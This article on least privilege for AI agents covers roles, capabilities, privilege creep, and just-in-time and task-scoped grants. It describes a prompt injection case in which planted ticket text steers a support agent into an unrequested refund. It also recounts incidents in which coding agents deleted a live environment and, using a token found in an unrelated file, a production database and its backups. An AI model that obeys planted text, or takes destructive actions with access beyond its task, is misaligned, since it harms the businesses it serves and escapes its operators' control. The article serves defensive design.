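# Just-in-time and task-scoped access for AI agents in role-based enterprise systems

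## Roles, tokens and capabilities: what an agent's permission consists of

Access control governs what people and programs may do with which data. In most companies, a system identifies who is making a request, looks up the roles that person or program holds, and allows whatever those roles permit. Companies now run AI agents inside the same systems. An AI agent is a program in which a language model receives a task in ordinary language, chooses which other programs to call, reads the results and continues until the task is complete. The access system treats an agent as another principal, meaning any person, program or agent to which a system can assign permissions.

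A role gives its holder standing permissions, which exist whether or not any current task needs them. The two main alternatives are just-in-time elevation, which activates extra permissions on request for a limited time, and task-scoped grants, which cover only the actions and resources of one task and end with it.

For example, an employee named Dana tells a shop's AI support agent to refund order 8812 for 40 euros and record the refund in ticket 311. Dana and the agent both hold the support role, which allows refunds of up to 500 euros on any order.

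### The access matrix

The usual picture of a permission comes from Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, who described access as a table. Each row belongs to a "domain", his neutral word for anything whose access can differ from that of its neighbours, such as a user or a running program. Each column belongs to an object that needs protection. The cell where they meet holds the access attributes, for instance "read" or "write". A corner of the shop's matrix might look like this:

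| | Order 8812 | Order 8813 | Ticket 311 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | read, refund up to €500 | read, refund up to €500 | read, write |
| Support agent | read, refund up to €500 | read, refund up to €500 | read, write |
| Auditor | read | read | read |

Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so Lampson thought it impractical to store the full table. Systems store it by column or by row instead. Each column becomes an access control list for one object. The list for order 8812 gives Dana and the agent "refund" and the auditor only "read". Each row becomes a capability list for one principal, and each entry pairs an object with the principal's rights to it. Lampson called such a pair a capability.

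Access control lists and capability lists contain the same cells of the access matrix, but they differ in what the requester presents. Under an access control list, the requester presents an identity, and the system searches the object's list for it. Under a capability list, the requester presents the entry itself. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) described a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that, when presented, proves the right to use the object named on it. A capability therefore both names a resource and carries the right to use it.

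Lampson also gave rules for passing rights on. Each attribute has a bit called the copy flag. A domain can copy an attribute to another domain only if the flag is set, and it can decide whether the recipient may copy it further. Without the flag, he argued, nobody could stop a buggy subordinate program from giving access away. In the shop, the flag would determine whether the support agent could pass its refund right to a second agent it had started for part of the work. Passing on a right in a narrower form than one holds it was later called attenuation.

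### Roles, attributes, relationships and tokens

If a shop's access matrix had a cell for every employee and every order, the shop would have to edit the matrix with each sale. In practice, companies write rules that let a system work out a cell when needed. Three families of rules are common.

Role-based access control groups permissions by job. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) defines a role as a set of transactions that its members can perform within an organization, where a transaction is a procedure together with the data it touches. Attribute-based access control evaluates attributes of the requester, the object, the operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions against a policy (Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues, 2014, *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*). A policy might allow support staff, during working hours, to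 refund orders delivered in the past 30 days. Relationship-based access control follows stored links between people and things. For example, Dana may refund order 8812 because Dana is assigned to ticket 311, which concerns that order.

The role model has a formal core, and one detail of it matters for agents. Write AR(s) for the role in which a subject s is currently active, and TA(r) for the transactions that role r authorizes. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's central rule is then

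exec(s, t) ⇒ t ∈ TA(AR(s)),

which means that s can execute transaction t only if t belongs to the active role. The arrow runs one way. Membership in the role is necessary, and a system remains free to demand more. Their own example is a trainee supervisor who holds the supervisor role while further restrictions cut it down to a subset of the usual transactions. A task-scoped grant could be a restriction of just this sort: the agent keeps the support role, and a second check reduces it to order 8812 for as long as Dana's task lasts. So the theory of roles leaves room for per-task limits, and what stood in their way was the work of administering them.

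Two components apply the rules, whatever the rules are. The policy decision point decides whether a request is allowed, and the enforcement point blocks or passes it accordingly. A reference system for attribute-based control from NIST, the US standards institute, lists them separately. When the agent asks the shop's payment service for a refund, the enforcement point in front of that service holds the request and sends the decision point the caller (the support agent), the action (a refund), the order number (8812) and the amount (40 euros). The decision point finds the support role, compares the amount with the 500-euro limit and returns "allow". It would return the same answer for 480 euros on order 8813. The details sent to the decision point don't include Dana's instruction, so no rule can refer to it.

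Agents rarely log in to each service separately. They usually attach an access token, a piece of data issued by an identity service, to their requests. A token usually has an audience (the service that should accept it), a scope (the kinds of action it covers) and an expiry (the time after which services must refuse it). The support agent's token might have the payment service as its audience, refunds as its scope and an expiry one hour away, but none of these fields would limit it to order 8812 or to 40 euros.

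This arrangement has an old precedent. Lampson observed that many systems check a requester against an access list once and then issue a capability for all later accesses, as when a program opens a file. The capability for an open file covers only that file, whereas a scope such as "refunds" covers every order in the shop.

A token also records an earlier access decision, which can become out of date. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on "every access to every object", and they advised scepticism about reusing the result of an earlier check to gain speed. If an administrator removes the agent from the support role at 10:05, a token that expires at 11:00 will keep working for 55 minutes unless the payment service checks the agent's permissions again.

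### Least privilege, and why companies settled for roles

The case for giving an agent less than a role rests on Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." This principle mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer privileged programs that can interfere with one another, and fewer to audit when someone suspects misuse.

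"The job" can mean the task at hand or the post a person holds. Ferraiolo and Kuhn, who also adopted least privilege, used the second meaning. In their account, an organization identifies the user's job, determines the minimum privileges it requires, and limits the user to those. For a support employee that minimum is large, because any order may draw a complaint and nobody knows in advance which ones will, so the role has to cover them all.

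Roles were attractive because they made administration easier. Ferraiolo and Kuhn argued that the transactions in a role change slowly, so an administrator only has to add newcomers to an existing role, move people between roles when their work changes, and delete all of a person's memberships when they leave. For organizations with high staff turnover, they called this "the only logical choice." NIST later made the same point more generally, noting that roles are relatively stable, while users and permissions are numerous and may change quickly. Another NIST page, *Role Based Access Control (RBAC)*, attributes the model's predominance to the lower cost of security administration.

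Provisioning people for each task would have eliminated that saving. A desk of 50 employees who each handle 40 tickets a day would need 2,000 grants and 2,000 revocations daily, all made correctly and without keeping customers waiting too long. Saltzer and Schroeder had already called changes to authorization during use "a severe complication". Their example was an owner who withdraws access to a file while someone is working on it. Revoking access immediately may ruin that person's work, but waiting until they finish may expose sensitive data.

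Companies therefore accepted over-grants, which are permissions a task does not need, to avoid under-grants, where work stops because a task lacks a permission it needs. The institute's December 1995 bulletin, *An Introduction to Role-Based Access Control*, warned that in less precisely controlled systems, people in a job category may get more privileges than they need because tailoring access is difficult and costly. The bulletin offered roles as the remedy. Roles are more precise than cruder categories, but a role can still include permissions that a single task does not need.

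With human staff, the misfit was tolerable partly because software was never the only safeguard. Saltzer and Schroeder listed contracts among the external mechanisms that can provide some of the protection. Dana could refund 500 euros to a friend this afternoon, but she has an employment contract and a manager who reads the monthly figures. An agent has no contract to lose, so a company that gives it Dana's role grants it her permissions without the restraints that made them acceptable.

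### A compiler that overwrote a billing file

Too much permission is only part of the problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy called a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, in a system directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive optional debugging output. Hardy's team then extended the compiler to collect statistics on language features and write them to a file named STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, the team gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing records, in a file named BILL. A user who learned the name gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. Because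 of the license, the operating system let the compiler open BILL, and debugging text replaced the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected them. The compiler could refuse to write output files outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to write elsewhere. It could refuse to write anything in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to the directory. Refusing BILL by name would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed. The output code was correct when the team wrote it and became wrong when the compiler got its licence, although nobody had changed it.

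He concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and could not specify which one applied to a given write. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between the two. Some applications soon needed more than two, and there were kinds of authority besides access to files.

The user made the compiler a confused deputy, which is a program induced to use its own authority for a party that lacks it. Ambient authority is authority that a program uses because of its identity, without choosing which right it exercises. Hardy did not use this second term, but later accounts apply it to his case. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, attribute the compiler's confusion to too much ambient authority.

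Hardy's own solution was to use capabilities. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT and use it when writing statistics. For debugging output, it would use a capability supplied by the user, and a user with no right to BILL could not supply one for that file. The lecture slides give a present-day version for Unix-like systems, in which a launcher program opens the debug file and passes the compiler the open file instead of its name. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities stop many but not all attacks of this kind.

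If the compiler's licence at Tymshare had covered only STAT, BILL would have been safe, but a user could still have named STAT as the output file and ruined the statistics. Hardy reminded anyone attempting a solution without capabilities that STAT needs protecting too. A time limit would have helped even less, because the compiler needed its licence whenever it ran, which was also when a user could mislead it.

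### When the principal is an agent

The compiler was a fixed program, so a patient engineer could have listed every place where it wrote to a file. Nobody can make such a list for an agent, because the model composes its calls as it runs.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) contrast agents with conventional applications, where authorization attaches to a logged-in user, an object or a transaction. With an agent, planning steps, retrieved documents, the output of earlier calls and arguments written by the model come between what the person asked for and what the service receives. They point out that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for a particular request. Dana's task reaches the agent as a sentence, and the agent has to turn "order 8812" into a field in a request to the payment service.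 It can get this wrong even without an attacker.

Attackers can also exploit an agent because it reads material that its user did not write. Surapani and colleagues observe that the services an agent calls, such as an email inbox, both need protection and supply untrusted content. Ticket 311 is another example. Suppose the customer has added a line to the ticket asking for a refund of 480 euros on order 9400. The agent opens the ticket to record Dana's refund. If the model treats the customer's line as an instruction, it sends a second request with the same valid token, and the enforcement point allows it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, which means planting text in material an agent will read so as to steer what it does. Surapani and colleagues classify it as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content uses the human user's authority.

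Roles give Dana no convenient way to grant an agent only the permissions a task needs. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's model, users cannot pass on permissions at their own discretion. For example, a doctor may prescribe medicine but may not transfer that power to a nurse. An administrator grants access by assigning whole roles, so the agent receives the entire support role for a task that needs only a small part of it.

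| | What the task needs | What the support role gives |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | read order 8812 | read any order |
| Refunds | one refund of €40 on order 8812 | refunds of up to €500 on any order |
| Tickets | read ticket 311 and add an entry | read and write any ticket |
| Duration | until the agent has recorded the refund | as long as the agent holds the role |

If a shop has 1,000 refundable orders of at least 500 euros each, the role lets the agent refund at least 500,000 euros, although its task involves only 40 euros.

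The last row of the table is the easiest to fix. If the agent held the support role for ten minutes per task instead of all day, the exposure window, the time in which a permission could be misused, would be much shorter. Credentials stolen from the agent overnight would be useless. The customer's line in ticket 311 would still mislead the agent, because the agent would read it during those ten minutes. To stop the refund on order 9400, the grant has to be narrower in the other rows too, and something other than the misled agent has to set its terms. Even then, the agent could write a false entry in ticket 311, because its task requires it to write there, much as the compiler had to be able to write to STAT. Every scheme of per-task access should therefore be judged on whether it changes what an attacker or a mistake can make an agent do, or only changes when the agent can be made to do it.

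## How unused permissions build up in company and cloud accounts

The support role in Dana's shop allows more than any single task needs, but all of its permissions are for support work. Real accounts often also hold permissions from a previous job, a finished project or a shortcut that nobody reversed. Security staff call this accumulation privilege creep. An agent given such an account also gets these old permissions.

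### How privilege creep happens

Employees who cannot open an order complain within minutes, but those with more access than they need have no reason to notice. Companies therefore usually face pressure to add permissions and rarely to remove them.

Job changes are the simplest way that unused permissions build up. Suppose Dana worked in the shop's warehouse before she moved to support. On her first day there, an administrator adds the support role because she cannot start without it. Nobody is waiting for her warehouse role to be removed, and her old team may want her help for another week or two, so the role stays. Two years later she can still adjust stock levels. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) recommends revoking all of an employee's high-risk permissions when that person changes roles.

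Then a new colleague joins, and the manager asks for "the same access as Dana". The administrator copies her account, including the warehouse role, for someone who has never worked in the warehouse. Granting access to a whole group has a similar effect. *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning* (2022) describes groups in which every member can reach cloud resources that only some of them use. It uses the term "dormant permissions" for permissions that an identity holds but never uses, and notes that companies rarely trim their policies as the organization changes.

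In cloud systems, developers grant many of the excess permissions themselves. A cloud policy lists the actions a program may perform and the resources it may perform them on. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud service, AWS, has 106 actions for its S3 file storage alone. A developer who doesn't want to work out which ones a program needs can write "s3:\*", where the asterisk is a wildcard that grants all 106. Even if the program only reads files, it can then delete them. A second wildcard in the resource field extends these permissions to every file store in the company's account.

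A policy can also come to grant more access without anyone at the company changing it. When a provider adds an action to a service, an existing wildcard covers it. Providers can also edit the ready-made policies they offer. Yeboah-Duako and Datta cite a case from December 2021, when AWS mistakenly gave a support policy the right to read stored files, though the policy was meant to expose only metadata.

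Pilot projects are another source of broad credentials. A team testing a new program gives it wide access because the test system holds nothing valuable. When the pilot succeeds and launch approaches, the team reuses the same role in the live system because narrowing it might break something. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) lists this reuse among its common findings and advises companies to treat development permissions only as a starting point for the live system.

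Programs usually run under service accounts, which belong to software rather than to a person. When an employee leaves, the personnel department records a final date. A program has no such date, as Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) points out, and its account may just stop being used. Developers sometimes write the account's credentials directly into code, so an administrator who finds an account without an owner cannot easily tell what would stop working if the account were deleted. In its 2021 report, Microsoft said that more than 85% of organizations had over-permissive accounts left behind by completed projects.

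Access reviews are supposed to catch unused permissions. Every few months, a manager receives a list of the team's permissions and confirms or removes each one. With 50 employees and 30 permissions each, that makes 1,500 decisions, many about permissions whose names mean little to the manager. Removing the wrong one stops somebody's work, while keeping an unnecessary one causes the manager no immediate trouble, so approving the whole list is tempting. Bulk approval also makes unnecessary permissions look as if someone recently checked them.

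### What the permission gap counts

The usual measure of the excess is the permission gap:

gap = 1 − (permissions used ÷ permissions granted).

If an account has 100 permissions and its holder uses 20, the gap between granted and used permissions is 80%. This gap is hard to measure because it requires deciding what counts as one permission and how long to monitor the account.

Suppose Dana's account gives her access to four systems: orders, tickets, customers and stock. Together they hold 50,000 records. She can perform two kinds of action in each system, such as reading and refunding an order, for a total of eight. She handles 40 tickets a day, each about a different order. She occasionally looks up a customer's details, and she exports the customer list once a year for a mailing. She never uses the stock system.

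| Counting unit | One day | 90 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of action (8 granted) | 4 used, gap 50% | 5 used, gap 37.5% | 6 used, gap 25% |
| System (4 granted) | 2 used, gap 50% | 3 used, gap 25% | 3 used, gap 25% |
| Record (50,000 granted) | 80 used, gap 99.84% | 5,000 used, gap 90% | 20,000 used, gap 60% |

The measured gap for the same employee, doing the same work with the same account, can be anywhere from 25% to 99.84%, depending on the period studied and what is counted. A longer period can only lower the figure. Dana needs the export permission every year for the mailing, but it looks unused in a 90-day study that doesn't include the mailing. Counting records raises the figure because few people open most of the records they can reach.

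For an agent, the unit used to count permissions matters more than the period covered. Refunding order 8812 and recording it in ticket 311 takes four of the account's eight kinds of action, so half the account is necessary by that count, but the task needs only two of the 50,000 records. If the shop removed every kind of action that Dana hadn't used in a year, she would lose access to stock but could still refund any order. The agent could still follow the customer's line in ticket 311 asking for a refund on order 9400. A company can therefore close its permission gap, as most studies count it, and still give each task access to far more records than it needs.

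### What the measurements found

The most quoted recent figure, that 96% of permissions go unused, comes from the *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), a joint study by Oso, which sells software for managing permissions, and the data-security company Cyera. The other measurements in the table cover cloud systems, where an "identity" is an account belonging to a person or a program.

| Study | Sample | Period | Result |
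|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2021 | more than 150 organizations | not given | over 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions |
| Microsoft, 2023 | more than 500 risk assessments | not given for permission use | identities used 1% of their permissions |
| Microsoft, 2024 | 209 million identities | 2023 | identities used 2% of their permissions |
| Oso and Cyera, 2026 | 2.4 million workers, 3.6 billion application permissions | 90 days | workers used 4% of their permissions |
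| Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026 | 789 open-source AWS applications | none, since they analysed code | applications needed 0.35% of their permissions |

Oso defines a permission as a type of action on a type of resource, so a worker who can read a thousand documents and reads only one has used that permission in full. Even by this fairly forgiving count, 96% of permissions went unused. Oso measured records separately and found that workers opened 9% of the sensitive data they could access.

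Much of the 96% appears to come from people who never use an application. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) reports that in most applications, only 4 in 100 workers took any action during the 90 days. The other 96 had working credentials but never opened the system. The active workers used 17% of their permissions. These figures don't obviously fit together, because if the active workers held an average share of permissions, total use would be about 0.7%, not 4%. Differences between applications might explain the gap, but neither company shows how.

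A company can close an account that nobody uses, but an account with more permissions than its user needs requires a different fix. If the company lets an agent use a working employee's account, the more relevant figure is the 83% of permissions that active users don't use.

Microsoft's reports cannot show a trend because the 2021 figure counts identities below a threshold, the later two give the share of permissions used, and the set of customers changed between editions. The 2024 edition also found that the share of service accounts that were inactive fell from 80% to 40% in a year. Microsoft credits its own permissions product for the improvement but gives no comparison with companies that did not use it.

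Yeboah-Duako and Datta, at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, provide the main measurement from outside the industry. Their tool, PrivLess, reads an application's source code, finds each call to a cloud service and works out the permission that call requires. It then compares the result with the policy the developers wrote. Because PrivLess measures which permissions the code needs rather than which ones are used, it counts a permission for a yearly job as necessary even if nobody ran the job last month.

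Across the 789 applications, developers had granted 538,390 permissions and the code needed 1,896, an excess of 99.65%. But PrivLess found excess permissions in only 376 of the applications, or 47.7%. Wildcards explain much of the difference. One "s3:\*" adds 106 permissions to the total, and the ten applications with an unrestricted wildcard each added every action on every AWS service. Applications with wildcards had an excess of 98.69%, against 61.78% for those without. The medians were 9 permissions granted and 1 needed, which describe an ordinary application better than the pooled percentage.

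One example from the study shows how even a modest shared role can grant unneeded access. A task-management program had five small functions that shared a policy with six permissions, though each function needed only one. The function that listed tasks could also delete them, so an attacker who took it over could have wiped the records. Giving each function only the permission it needed would have removed 83.3% of its access. The study covers only public code on one cloud provider, so its 99.65% figure is not an estimate for employees' accounts.

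The other figures come from companies that sell products to address the problem. These companies can choose the unit, the period and the customers they study, and outsiders cannot rerun the analysis because the logs are private. In Oso's *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are*, chief executive Graham Neray writes that he had offered to shave his head if the study proved him wrong. He also calls the study the first attempt in fifty years to measure the problem, although Microsoft had published its cloud figures in 2021.

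Its customers are also an unusual sample. In Oso's press release, *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026), Neray reasoned that the average company must be worse because those in the study already invest in access security. That is plausible, but companies with unusually complicated permissions also have more reason to buy access security tools. There is good evidence that a large gap exists, since academic researchers with nothing to sell found one by a different method. The exact percentages deserve much less trust, and a company that wants to know its own gap has to measure it.

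### When an agent inherits the account

Dana's right to export the customer list is harmless for most of the year because she doesn't want to use it. Her right to adjust stock is even safer, since she may have forgotten she has it. The access system provides neither of these protections, and the enforcement point treats a permission unused for two years as just as valid as one she used this morning.

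If the support agent runs under Dana's account, its software can present every action available to that account to the model as a tool, including the ones Dana forgot. Dana would ignore a line in ticket 311 asking for the full customer list, but an agent that misreads the line as a valid instruction could carry it out at once. The permission could then be used even if Dana didn't remember it or want to use it.

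Sellers tend to claim more for this argument than their data support. Oso's study measured only human workers, but Oso predicts in its press release that agents "will exercise every capability available to them". Its full report includes an example of an agent reading 100% of the records in seconds, which it labels as illustrative. Most agents make a few calls and stop. The data support only the narrower claim that unused permissions become available to a program that can act on them within seconds and whose actions are hard to predict.

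Okta, which sells identity software, surveyed more than 300 security executives for its *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026). The survey found organizations applying human identity policies to agents and relying on shared credentials with broad permissions.

### Two incidents

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. According to the Financial Times, as summarized by The Standard, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* adds the employees' claim that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required.

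Amazon disputes much of this. It blames the interruption on user error and a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon says the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer inquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also said the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false.

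The two accounts agree on the permissions but differ on how much the AI mattered. Amazon is right that the role would have let a person delete the environment, but that doesn't establish how likely an engineer would have been to do it, or whether a colleague would have stopped the plan. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, though The Stack noted that the company did not say who counts as a peer.

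In the second case, the agent found a credential itself. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, had its production database deleted on April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The company's founder, Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a day later. He says that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

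To do so, the agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could also delete storage. In a single request that took nine seconds, the agent deleted the production database and the backups stored in the same volume. Crane also published the agent's written "confession" to breaking its safety rules. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but Railway confirms both the request and the token's broad access.

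In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the deletion, written after Railway had recovered the data. He says the token covered the whole account and that tokens limited to one workspace or project already existed, but he concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but deletions requested directly by software took effect at once. Railway has since extended the delay to those requests.

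Crane had complained that customers could not restrict tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab's list of narrower tokens answers part of that complaint, but Crane has a point about operations. The Daily WTF observed that even a project token could do anything within its environment, so a token made for changing domain settings in production could also delete production storage. A more careful customer could have put fewer systems at risk, but could not have limited one of these tokens to domain settings.

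If the PocketOS token had expired soon after the last domain change, it would have been useless by the time the agent found it in that file. A time limit would not have stopped the AWS deletion, because the engineer's role was in use when Kiro acted and would have been active under temporary access too. Preventing the deletion required a role that could not delete the environment, or a second person who could refuse the action.

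## The first view: grant access only while the task runs

Supporters of temporary elevation would say the real fault in the PocketOS deletion was that the token still worked. Stolen and forgotten credentials can do harm only while a system accepts them, so in this view each permission should exist only while a task needs it.

In *What is just-in-time access?*, Badman and Kosinski (2026) argue that least privilege, usually understood as a limit on how much an account can reach, should also take into account how long the account holds its permissions. They write for IBM, which sells software for managing access. Their example is an administrator who needs a database a few times a month but can reconfigure it at any time. Dana's yearly export of the customer list is a more extreme case. If the shop let her activate that permission for one hour when the mailing was due, she would hold it for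 one of the year's 8,760 hours. A thief with her password would usually have to pass further checks before exporting anything.

Expiry also means that nobody has to remember to remove a temporary permission, because it ends unless someone renews it. Removing the wrong permission does less harm, too. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* suggests turning an apparently excessive role into one that people can request, instead of revoking it for good. The shop could do this with Dana's old warehouse role, so she could request it if her former team needed her for a day.

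Companies built service accounts for programs that run for years, but an agent may finish in minutes, as Silverlock notes in *The Agent Access Model*, a design that the network company Cloudflare published in August 2026. A long-lived key then stays behind in memory, logs or settings, where someone else can use it. Periodic access reviews are too slow to help. Kerravala (2026) argues in *In the agentic era, standing privilege must go* that governance has followed a calendar, while agents act from one tool call to the next.

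Badman and Kosinski support their case with IBM's finding that 32% of the incidents its response team handled in a year involved the abuse of valid accounts. That is good evidence that attackers often log in with real credentials. The figure does not distinguish permissions that were idle at the time from those the owner was using that day, so the share of incidents that temporary elevation would have prevented is unknown.

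The strictest version of this view is zero standing privilege, a term that Badman and Kosinski trace to the research firm Gartner. No identity holds elevated access by default, and the system grants it for each task and removes it afterward. "Elevated" usually refers to administrators' powers, whereas Dana's support role is everyday access. A shop could therefore claim zero standing privilege while its support agent could still refund any order all day.

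### Permissions that run out

Before the products existed, Thomas and Sandhu (1993) argued in *Towards a task-based paradigm for flexible and adaptable access control* that authorization should follow tasks instead of pairs of users and objects. They developed this into a family of models in *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)* (1997). They were writing about workflows, in which an organization sets the steps in advance. They argued that permissions not automatically linked to those steps are granted too early or too late and probably remain long after the work has ended.

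They took their basic unit from paper forms. When a clerk signs a sales order, the signature allows certain actions for a limited time, and the clerk answers for them. The computer version is an "authorization-step". It lists the people who may approve the step, records who did, and holds the permissions that the approval activates. For the refund, any of the support staff could approve the step. It would record Dana as the approver and permit one refund for order 8812 and one entry in ticket 311.

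Thomas and Sandhu wrote the difference from ordinary access control as a change in what a permission contains. An entry in the access matrix combines a subject, an object and an action, so the set of permissions P satisfies

P ⊆ S × O × A.

In their model it satisfies

P ⊆ S × O × A × U × AS,

where U stands for usage and validity counts and AS for authorization-steps. The agent's entry in the matrix reads "agent, order 8812, refund". The task-based entry would add "one use, under the step Dana approved". Each use lowers the count, and when the count reaches its limit the system switches the permission off.

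A step is dormant until a task invokes it. If processing succeeds, the step becomes valid, and its permissions work only from then on. It becomes invalid after its last permitted use or when it is revoked, and the system deletes it. A valid step can be put on hold, which suspends its permissions without cancelling them. Dana's manager could use a hold to question the refund before the money was sent. Rules can also set the order of steps, such as requiring the refund before the ticket entry.

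Every permission also belongs to exactly one step, and so to one task, which matters a good deal for agents. If the agent were working on 20 refunds at once, it could use its permission to refund order 8812 in Dana's task but not in the other 19.

Thomas and Sandhu presented concepts and were still building a prototype, so they reported no results. They also relied on a security officer to model the policies for each workflow, which is hard to do for an agent that chooses its steps as it goes. Other models of the period tied permissions to time alone. In a 1996 workflow model by Atluri and Huang, as Thomas and Sandhu describe it, a subject has a privilege on an object for a certain interval. Temporal role models limit when a role is active, so the support role might work only during Dana's shift. Today's commercial services are closer to these time-based models than to Thomas and Sandhu's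 1997 model, because they limit how long a permission lasts and generally do not count its uses.

### From eligible to active

Microsoft's service for temporary elevation is Privileged Identity Management, part of its Entra identity software. A role assignment can be active, which means it works without further action by its holder, or eligible, which means the holder can activate the role when needed. Both types give the same access, and an eligible assignment can itself be permanent.

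Suppose an administrator has made Dana eligible for a role that can export the customer list. According to Microsoft's instructions, she selects the role, passes a second identity check, chooses a duration up to the administrator's maximum and enters a reason. She can narrow the scope to particular resources. If the role requires approval, a named approver must first approve the request. The service then adds an active assignment within seconds, and removes it within seconds when the time runs out or Dana ends it herself. Administrators can download the history for an audit.

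Of these fields, only the duration and the scope limit what Dana can do. The reason and the ticket number, which Microsoft's request format also includes, help an approver or a later investigator understand the request, but entering "ticket 311" would not restrict the role to work on that ticket.

Revocation may also fail if an application has stored the fact that Dana holds the role and keeps letting her in after it is revoked. The application has to check her role again, as it does when a token outlives a change of role.

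In Google's service, an "entitlement" defines who may request which roles, the maximum duration, and whether a request needs a justification or approval. A successful request produces a grant. The service allows up to two successive levels of approval, with up to five approvals at each, and a request expires if nobody decides on it within 24 hours. The requester can end the grant as soon as the work is done. Otherwise the service revokes the roles at the end of the period.

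Agents can both request access and approve it. Google lets an agent's identity request a role for an automated task, and lets a service account or another agent approve requests by checking them against a ticketing system. In the shop, an automatic rule might confirm that ticket 311 is open and assigned to Dana. Badman and Kosinski consider such rules unavoidable for programs that request access thousands of times a day. They reserve human approval for sensitive requests and add a "break-glass" route for emergencies, which gives access immediately but logs it heavily and alerts the security team.

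Under this scheme, an account remains eligible for a role after the permission ends. SpecterOps, a security company that maps routes attackers can take through Microsoft systems, warns that whoever takes over an eligible account could activate its role or use an activation already under way. The main obstacles for the attacker are the second identity check and the approver. But an agent has no phone on which to confirm a login. It typically proves its identity with a signed token or a certificate, which works just as well when a planted instruction has prompted the request. The check confirms that the request came from the agent, but not that Dana's task requires the access.

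### Activating the role or issuing a session

Cloud providers have another way of giving temporary access, in which the limits belong to the credential. On Amazon's cloud, a program can "assume" a role and receive temporary credentials for it. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* explains that the program may attach a session policy, a list of permissions that applies only to those credentials. It can write this list on the fly, as AWS notes, without creating a new role. If R is the set of actions the role allows and S the set the session policy allows, the session can perform

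E = R ∩ S,

that is, only what appears in both. In AWS's example, a role can list, read, write and delete the files in a storage area. The session policy names everything except deletion, so the session cannot delete.

For the refund, R contains refunds of up to 500 euros on any order. S would contain permission to refund up to 40 euros on order 8812, read that order, and read and add to ticket 311. The support role allows all of this, so E equals S. If someone mistakenly wrote 600 euros into the session policy, the role would still cap the refund at 500. If the program left out the session policy, which AWS treats as optional, E would be the whole role.

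The table compares three ways of giving the agent its access. The temporary versions both run from 10:00 to 10:10.

| Request | Standing support role | Support role activated for ten minutes | Session for order 8812 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 on order 8812 at 10:02 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| €480 on order 9400 at 10:03 | allowed | allowed | refused |
| another €40 on order 8812 at 10:05 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
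| €480 on order 9400 at 23:00 | allowed | refused | refused |

Activation changes the outcome only for the request at 23:00. The session also blocks the refund on order 9400 while the agent is working, though how well such limits contain a misled agent depends on what the task permits. Neither arrangement prevents a second 40-euro refund on the correct order. Thomas and Sandhu's usage count would prevent it, as would a payment service that tracked refunds against the price paid.

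The gap between the two widens when the desk is busy. Suppose the agent takes over the desk's 2,000 tickets a day and activates the support role for ten minutes each time. That adds up to 20,000 minutes of activation in a 480-minute working day, or about 42 activations running at any moment, so the role would effectively be active all day. Temporary elevation is much more useful for Dana's export permission, which she rarely needs, than for the support role, which the agent always needs.

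Activating the role with a narrower scope would only partly help. Google's service, for example, attaches each temporary role to the requester's identity. If the agent handled all 42 tasks under one identity, each task could use the permissions granted for the other 41. Separate sessions keep those permissions apart, much as Thomas and Sandhu wanted, if the software gives each task only its own credentials.

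A trusted component outside the model therefore has to request the session. This component is the grant service, which issues and revokes temporary permissions. If the agent could assume the support role itself, it could ask for credentials without a session policy. The grant service must also add to the session policy any limit that applies to Dana personally, because AWS evaluates only the role and the session policy, not the permissions of whoever requested the session. If Dana were a trainee with a refund limit of 30 euros, a session limited only by the support role would let the agent refund 40 euros on her instruction.

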